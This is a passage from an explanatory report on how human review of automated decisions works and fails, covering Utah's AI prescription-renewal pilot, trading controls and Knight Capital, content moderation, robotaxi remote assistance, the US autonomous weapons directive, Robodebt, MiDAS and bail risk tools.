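It is unclear how much harm those 22 would do. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the state medical board, reports that the risks in the disputed cases were generally mild and that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians regularly disagree about renewals, some of the disputed cases must reflect differences between physicians, not errors by the software. But agreement does not prove that a renewal was right. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each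 case from information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the database did not show it, the software and the physician could both approve a dangerous combination. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every renewal needs a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions with other medicines, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

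The state refused the next day, arguing that the pilot was operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but it relies on the review that the later phases are meant to remove. The American College of Physicians focused on those later phases and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective.

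The state argues more convincingly that existing renewals often involve little review. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes covering clinicians who approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent test results. Pharmacists in Utah can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without renewals by software, some of them may run out of medicine.

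The office admits that these comparisons do not settle the matter, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. A full medical record is also most useful for patients with long-term illnesses, whom the pilot is meant for, because their kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the original prescription. The office still decided not to require access to records, since that would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and note the reasons given by those who decline.

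It also proposed more human review for the riskier medicines. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. Unlike universal review or a random 5% sample, this concentrates physicians' time where a mistake would do the most damage.

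The benefits are still mostly a prediction. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, including being unable to afford them. Faster renewals can help only some of the people who have this difficulty. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its web page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

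The doctor who signs a prescription is normally legally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided whether a company whose AI does the same job has the same responsibility. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its software, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot.

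Under the contract, the state's licensing division will not discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as they relied on the software and had no contact with the patient. This keeps them out of what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Patients can still sue the company, so the wording of its terms matters more.

Mello considers most of the medicines on the list low-risk but warns that one approval can quickly lead to much wider use. Utah approved three more clinical pilots in October 2026, including Nolla's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one of them, which will plan physical therapy for pelvic floor problems. The state seems to have learned from the dispute, as Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the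 reviews.

### Doctors who become used to AI

Plans to keep a doctor available for difficult cases assume that the doctor will stay skilled. A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, gives some reason to doubt this. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez counts colonoscopy and breast screening among the uses of medical AI with the strongest evidence of benefit.

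In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had become used to it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

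A fall of six percentage points is large, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the study cannot show that AI caused the fall because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use it. The patients examined in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

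A better test of whether using AI affects how well doctors work without it would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then have both groups do a set of examinations unaided. Until someone runs such a trial, hospitals that rely on doctors as a safeguard could at least track how much those doctors find without AI. MASAI cannot answer the question for radiologists, because it did not measure how well they read mammograms without AI afterwards.

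### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

Even a doctor who has lost no skill may be a poor check on software that is much better at the task. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians separately asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

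Suppose that one of these physicians reviewed the AI's diagnoses, and that the physician was equally likely to know the answer whether the AI was right or wrong:

| Per 100 cases | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, physician would be right | 6 | 9 |
| AI right, physician would be wrong | 53 | 42 |

On the hard cases, the physician could correct at most six errors. Even if they corrected all six, they would improve on the AI's accuracy only if they wrongly overrode fewer than six of its 83 correct diagnoses, and their own answer would differ from the AI's in 53 of those. Very few people could tell so reliably which disagreements were the AI's errors. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that adding a person usually makes results worse when the AI is better than the person.

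The table's assumption may be wrong in either direction. Cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for physicians too, and a reviewer would then correct fewer than six errors. But physicians and the AI might fail on different cases, as people and AI did with the bird photographs, and a reviewer could then correct more than six.

A doctor can also help without knowing the right diagnosis. In a simulation, the case supplies the answers to the AI's questions, but a real patient may be confused, leave something out or describe a symptom badly. A doctor in the room can notice that the patient looks much sicker than the record suggests and correct the information before the AI uses it. If the AI recommends a risky operation, the doctor can ask for one more test to confirm or rule out its diagnosis, rather than replace that diagnosis with their own. A hospital could therefore require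 a doctor's approval for dangerous treatments and let the AI's diagnosis stand in the meantime.

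## Trading, content moderation, driving and weapons

A doctor can usually spare a few minutes to check an AI system's diagnosis, but nobody could approve every order from a trading program or every movement of a driverless car's steering wheel in time. Social media platforms have time to check some posts, but they remove so many that checking every removal would be expensive. With weapons, the time available ranges from seconds when a missile is approaching to days when officers are planning a strike on a chosen target.

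People still review the software in all four sectors, mostly before it goes into use, while it is running, or after someone complains.

### Why a trading order cannot wait

Trading software responds to other traders' offers, which can vanish within a fraction of a second. If a person took ten seconds to approve an order, the price that prompted it would often have changed. Waiting can also cause losses. When news arrives, a firm that is always offering to buy and sell a share has to update its offers before faster traders profit from the old ones.

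There are also too many orders for people to review. In 2012 a faulty system at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. If a person took ten seconds to approve each trade, keeping up would have taken about 15,000 people.

EU law therefore requires human approval at the stage when a firm deploys a trading algorithm, rather than for each order. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must test an algorithm before using it or changing it substantially, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. Once the algorithm is running, software checks each order against limits on price, value and quantity before it leaves the firm. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

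People also supervise the algorithm while it trades ("on the loop"). The trader in charge of it and a separate risk-control team must monitor it in real time, and warnings of unexpected activity must reach staff within five seconds. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality"). It must also regularly test that staff with the authority to act can reach each other in an emergency, even outside trading hours.

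Exchanges have their own five-second limit for alerts. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, alerts need to be as close to instantaneous as technology allows. Even so, a system as fast as Knight's would make about 7,400 trades in five seconds, so automatic limits have to contain the damage until a person can respond.

This kind of supervision takes little staff time per order because the hours worked depend on how long the market is open, not on how many orders the firm sends. Two people who watch a system for eight hours while it places a million orders together spend less than a tenth of a second per order.

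### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how Knight's system failed. The software that sent Knight's orders to the market still contained a function the firm no longer used. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this check.

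When the market opened on 1 August, orders for the new programme activated the old function on the eighth server. That function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the system that sent orders, so it could not stop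 them when the firm exceeded its own financial limits.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the loss had grown steadily, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, and an automatic stop after five seconds to less than $1 million.

Knight's staff could not diagnose the fault while it was losing $10 million a minute, and the case is often used to show that people are too slow to supervise trading. However, a second technician could have compared the eight servers before the market opened, probably in a few minutes. Knight was already subject to a US rule requiring risk controls, and the SEC charged it with breaking that rule, which shows that a legal requirement for controls does not ensure that they work.

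### How much content people review

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures on how they moderate content. The table gives TikTok's EU figures, taken from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* and Drecksler's (2026) *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. The third row and the earlier number of moderators are calculated from the other figures.

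| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 112 million | 104 million |
| Removed by software without prior human review | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Other removals | 6.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Moderators covering the EU | 3,674 | 3,738 |

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024, so it has cut their number by about 41%.

People could approve every removal, but it would be costly. If TikTok's current moderators did nothing else, each would have to check about 220 removals per working day, with roughly two minutes for each. At an illustrative cost of €40,000 a year per moderator, that comes to about 72 cents per removal. But the moderators already have other work, including judging posts they decide to leave up, so TikTok would have to hire many more. Approving every post before it appeared would be a much larger task, since most posts break no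 rules and are not counted in these figures.

The main objection to requiring a person to approve removals in advance is that harmful posts would stay up until someone reviewed them. A video of an attack can spread widely in that time. EU law gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content once an authority orders them to. A platform could meet that deadline with staff on call, but software can act before most people have seen the post.

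Software also makes many mistakes at this scale. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. If the other 2.4% were wrong, software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months. The true number could be higher if TikTok treated a removal as correct whenever nobody complained, because it would have missed every mistake that users did not challenge.

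### Complaints that software may not decide alone

The DSA relies on user complaints to correct these mistakes. Users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform removes their post, suspends their account or makes their content harder to find. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". The smallest platforms are exempt.

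As in the GDPR, the word "solely" leaves a gap, because staff could approve the software's recommendations in bulk. The rule does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a complaint, or require the reviewer to look at the post before seeing the software's answer.

According to the European Commission, users have complained about 165 million moderation decisions since the DSA took full effect in February 2024, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Over two years, that is about 226,000 complaints a day across all platforms. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 940 people working eight hours every day. Large companies can therefore afford human review of complaints, though two minutes would be too short for a difficult case.

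The 30% figure shows that review often changes the result, but it does not show what share of mistakes it corrects. Suppose that software removes 1,000 posts and 24 of the removals are wrong. The platform could reverse 30% of complaints in either of these situations:

| | Many affected users complain | Few affected users complain |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about wrong removals | 18 | 6 |
| Complaints about correct removals | 42 | 14 |
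| Share of complaints that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Share of wrong removals corrected | 75% | 25% |

To find out which is closer to the truth, a platform would have to audit a random sample of the removals that nobody challenged.

Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases. The bodies also depend on platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, reports that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed to judge the decision.

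### Safety drivers and remote assistants

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres a second. If a person needed two seconds to review each movement of the wheel, the car would travel about 27 metres before they could approve it. Self-driving software therefore steers and brakes by itself, and people supervise it in one of two ways.

A *safety driver* sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, mainly during testing, and takes over if something goes wrong. Safety drivers cost as much as ordinary drivers and don't always prevent accidents. An Uber with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The lapses of attention that Bainbridge described are especially dangerous when a driver has only a second or two to react.

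A *remote assistant* works from an office and helps when the car sends a request. For example, a car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones might send pictures and a question about which lane is open. The assistant answers, but the software continues to drive. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its staff had never driven its cars remotely on US roads. Waymo said that in rare cases some of them could tell a stopped car to move forward at two miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, but that they had done this only in training.

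In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control*. Its cars drove over 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants worked about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

At an illustrative $30 an hour, remote assistance would cost about 88 cents per ride. A safety driver in each car would cost about $20 per ride, or 23 times as much, if the cars averaged 15 miles an hour. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to HumanProgress, but has since relaxed the rule. Under the old ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 assistants on duty instead of 70.

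So few assistants can keep up only if the cars don't all request help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat the dark lights as stop signs, but some first sent an assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo said the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion. If each request takes a minute, 70 assistants can handle 4,200 an hour, but 800 cars each sending a request every ten minutes would send 4,800.

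Waymo's ratio also does not show how often its cars need help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for that figure, and about their remote assistants' qualifications, locations and connection delays. Some assistants work overseas, which Markey considers a risk to safety and national security. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and asked federal officials to investigate. Without the number of requests, a regulator cannot tell how much spare capacity a company has for days when unusually many cars need help.

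### Laws that would put a person on board

Some legislators want every driverless truck or taxi to carry a trained person. California's legislature passed bills requiring this for heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024, with support from the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers. Governor Newsom vetoed both, arguing in the first veto that the state's motor vehicle department already had the authority to set suitable safety rules.

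Supporters point out that a loaded truck can weigh up to 80,000 pounds, so a software error can kill several people. They also argue that a person on board can deal with a burst tyre or shifting cargo, and that the laws would protect drivers' jobs. Driverless trucks have covered far fewer miles than driverless taxis, so there is less evidence about their rare accidents.

Opponents can cite a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's researchers estimated that the company's taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. This is good evidence that a taxi can be safe without a driver, although it comes from the company. It does not establish whether driverless trucks are safe, because trucks are heavier, take longer to stop and spend more time at motorway speeds.

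The comparison also leaves out automated trucks with a person on board, which these laws would require. Researchers would need crash rates for the same truck with and without a person on board to know whether that person makes it safer. Records of how often safety drivers take over during testing are a poor substitute, because in many of those cases the software might have avoided a crash by itself.

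Keeping a person on board a driverless truck adds delays as well as wages. US rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before 10 hours off duty. At 60 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes a driverless truck about 17 hours, not counting stops for fuel. If the same limit applied to the person on board, the trip would take about 27 hours, so the truck would carry fewer loads a week. A second person who worked while the first rested would avoid most of this delay but double the wages.

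A company may put someone on board even if the law does not require it. Aurora had begun running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025 when the truck's manufacturer asked it to return an observer to the driver's seat. Aurora did so, although it said this was unnecessary for safety. A rule could require an observer at first and remove the requirement after a set number of safe miles, as Utah plans to do with prescriptions.

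### What the US directive on weapons requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a human in the loop for every use of an autonomous weapon, though people often assume that US policy does. The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgement by approving each shot, or by deciding to switch on a weapon in a particular area for an hour.

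The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad.

| Type of weapon | The operator's role | Special approval by senior officials |
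|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group of targets | Not required |
| Supervised defence of crewed bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or mass attacks on them | Watches and can stop the weapon, which may select only objects as targets | Not required |
| Most other autonomous weapons | May have none after activation | Required before development and again before use |

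Similar exemptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and some non-lethal weapons used against objects.

Where the directive requires special approval, three senior officials must agree before development and again before the weapon goes into use. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgement, limits the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed an initial legal review. Before use, they need evidence from realistic tests, including tests of how an enemy might interfere with the weapon. Operators must be able to understand the system and switch it off, and engineers must be able to correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

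This is a demanding form of stage approval. A weapon needs both approvals again after a substantial change to its algorithm, its targets or where it is used. Repeating the approvals could become a heavy burden if AI developers updated the weapon's software every few months, depending on how officials interpreted "substantial". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

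### Missile defence and choosing targets

The exemption for defensive weapons reflects how little time their operators have. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, takes 67 seconds to cover 20 kilometres. At three times that speed it takes 22 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together and an officer takes five seconds to approve each interception, the last approval comes after 50 seconds. By then, any missile still in flight would be five kilometres away at the slower speed, and at the faster speed it would already have hit.

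Human approval may not prevent mistakes even when there is time for it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the software of a US Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. They had little time and relied on the software's faulty identification. People can contribute more by deciding in advance where and when the system may fire, and by making sure that friendly aircraft can identify themselves, than by approving each shot.

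By contrast, officers who choose a target in advance, such as a building, may have hours or days to check whether civilians are inside, and a wrong decision can kill people who posed no threat. The directive partly reflects this difference, because its exemptions for supervised autonomous weapons apply only when the target is an object, not a person.

But the US military increasingly values speed here too. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. In the doctrine, the military also warns that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, though it acknowledges that these raise serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon responded that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions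 and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the Pentagon was describing current ones. But even today, a person can be in the loop without contributing much. If software finds a target, recommends a strike and gives an officer ten seconds to agree, the weapon is still semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no special approval. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Senior officials could then test whether officers notice the software's mistakes before anyone relies on those officers to catch them.

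The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have been published by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

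The Pentagon is also trying to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo signed in September 2026, lawyers should review these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. These rules are reasonable for a defensive weapon that soldiers need now, as long as the first review was thorough.

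But a faster process needs enough reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, but filling the seven empty posts would cost very little.

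### The international talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. They did not agree to make it legally binding, but the experts who draft it will recommend whether it should be. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the decision a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

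About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would still allow a ship's missile defences. Governments that support such a treaty accept that their forces would sometimes attack more slowly. However, a government gives up little by voting to negotiate, especially if it has no such weapons, and several of the countries most likely to use them have not accepted the limits.

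### What speed rules out

Trading orders, steering movements and many missile interceptions happen too fast for a human to approve each one. People can still approve the system beforehand, limit what it may do, watch it and investigate its mistakes. For social media posts, cost is usually a bigger obstacle than speed. When officers choose targets in advance, there is often enough time to approve each one.

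Whether a supervisor can replace approval in advance depends on how much harm happens before the supervisor can stop the system:

harm before the system stops = harm per second × seconds needed to notice, decide and act

Knight Capital lost about $170,000 a second for 45 minutes. An automatic limit stops such losses sooner, and a cap on the size of trades reduces the loss per second. A supervisor with a stop button is enough only if the firm, or whoever else bears the loss, can afford the total lost before trading stops.

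The formula is less useful when a single decision can do irreversible harm. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post after a complaint, although the post loses its audience in the meantime, but nobody can reverse a fatal crash or a strike on the wrong building. In those cases people have to make the important decisions earlier, such as which roads a truck may use in fog, or where a weapon may fire and for how long. A law could require a named person to approve those limits and any later widening of them, which would take far fewer reviews than approving every action.

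## Case reports from benefits, insurance, courts and employment

Decisions about benefits, medical cover, bail and dismissal are usually slow enough for a person to check each one, and a mistake can do serious harm. Much of what is known about these checks comes from official inquiries, audits and court cases. Investigators can read internal records and question the people involved, so they can show in detail how a review failed. This evidence can't be used to estimate how often reviews fail, because governments rarely hold inquiries into systems that worked. Studies of bail courts and health insurers come closer to giving a failure rate because they also cover ordinary decisions.

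### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent claims and set penalties. Government Technology reports that some cases dated back to 2007. In most cases, no staff member was involved in the decision.

The agency later re-examined the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. The table gives the results from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). The last column and the totals are calculated from those results.

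| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the comparison does not establish that investigators halved the error rate. Staff also had information that the software lacked, because they had contacted the claimants in the second group, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

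The table also covers only people who received a penalty, so it leaves out everyone the investigators cleared. Suppose the software was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases it sent to investigators. If they cleared 73 of those 85 people and penalised everyone else, 12 of the remaining 27 findings would be wrong, or 44%, and the investigators' catch rate would be 86%. If the software was instead wrong in only 44 of every 100 cases and the investigators cleared nobody, the table would look the same, but their catch rate would be zero.

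In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. Intent is hard to establish from wage records, and a conversation with the claimant might have revealed an honest mistake. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million when it announced the results.

The investigators' own errors had a different main cause, which was the agency's practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter. When the agency had reviewed about half of their cases, 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged this way, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning throughout the quarter. Adding an investigator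 did little good where the investigator relied on the same average as the software. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with annual incomes. Its Robodebt scheme looked for benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

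Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$50. The scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people who claim benefits have irregular work.

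Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch between someone's tax records and reported income could ask the employer for payroll details. The scheme removed most of this work and left people to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, the department could calculate a debt from their average income.

The government expected the 2015 budget package that included the Robodebt scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*, it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and a later settlement was worth A$1.2 billion. The two figures overlap because most of the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also counted the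 costs of running the scheme, trying to repair it and holding inquiries into it, and criticised the "unreality" of the projected savings.

Human review of each debt would have helped only if the reviewer had to obtain real evidence of fortnightly income. A reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have approved the false debt in the example.

A minister and then the Cabinet had also approved the scheme itself before it began, which is a form of stage approval. But the commission found that officials had shown little interest in whether the scheme was legal and that some had colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis, according to the extract in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It also found that outside checks, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, were ineffective. Approval gives little protection if the people seeking it can hide the main problem from the people giving it.

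### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why the model had rated an application as risky.

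An official in that position has a reason to be suspicious but no particular fact to check. The official cannot tell whether the score reflects a real inconsistency or the applicant's nationality. Clearing the family means contradicting the system without knowing what the score was based on.

The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and it often demanded that parents repay a full year's benefits because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Deference to the model was only part of the problem. The authority also interpreted the repayment rules very harshly, so an official who correctly found a missing signature could still have ruined a family by applying those rules.

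### Judges who overrule bail predictions

In many American courts, a risk tool predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges make the final decision, and they often disagree with the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large US city. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

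A strict judge might override the tool simply to detain more people, which would not show that the judge was worse at predicting who would cause trouble. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the tool

If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared that group with the 80% whom the tool rated least risky. The judge had detained some of the people in the tool's group, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Courts assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone at the same level of risk.

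On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% did better than the tool. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often, but seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

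A court would have difficulty letting only the best judges override the tool. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges belonged to the better group. The judges also had little chance to learn anything new from defendants, because they usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes.

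By contrast, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that a risk tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge either did or did not receive the tool's recommendation. Following the tool automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

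The two studies used different tools and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they did not penalise the tool for recommending detention too often. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the tool's recommendations as issued. A tool could rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still give worse advice if its designers set the threshold for bail too low.

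*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from written files. The judges were much stricter than the tool. Where it favoured release without bail, judges who did not see its recommendation set cash bail in about 80% of cases, and those who saw it did so in about 72%.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, found that judges often override the tools, that the tools have at most a modest effect on decisions, and that there is no evidence judges rely on them too much. The radiologists and software testers accepted many more wrong suggestions, possibly because judges had made these decisions for years without software and had firm views of their own. In bail courts, wrongful overrides may therefore be a bigger problem than automation bias.

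In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. A judge may find it easier to release someone if some of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on the tool.

### Insurance refusals that nobody appeals

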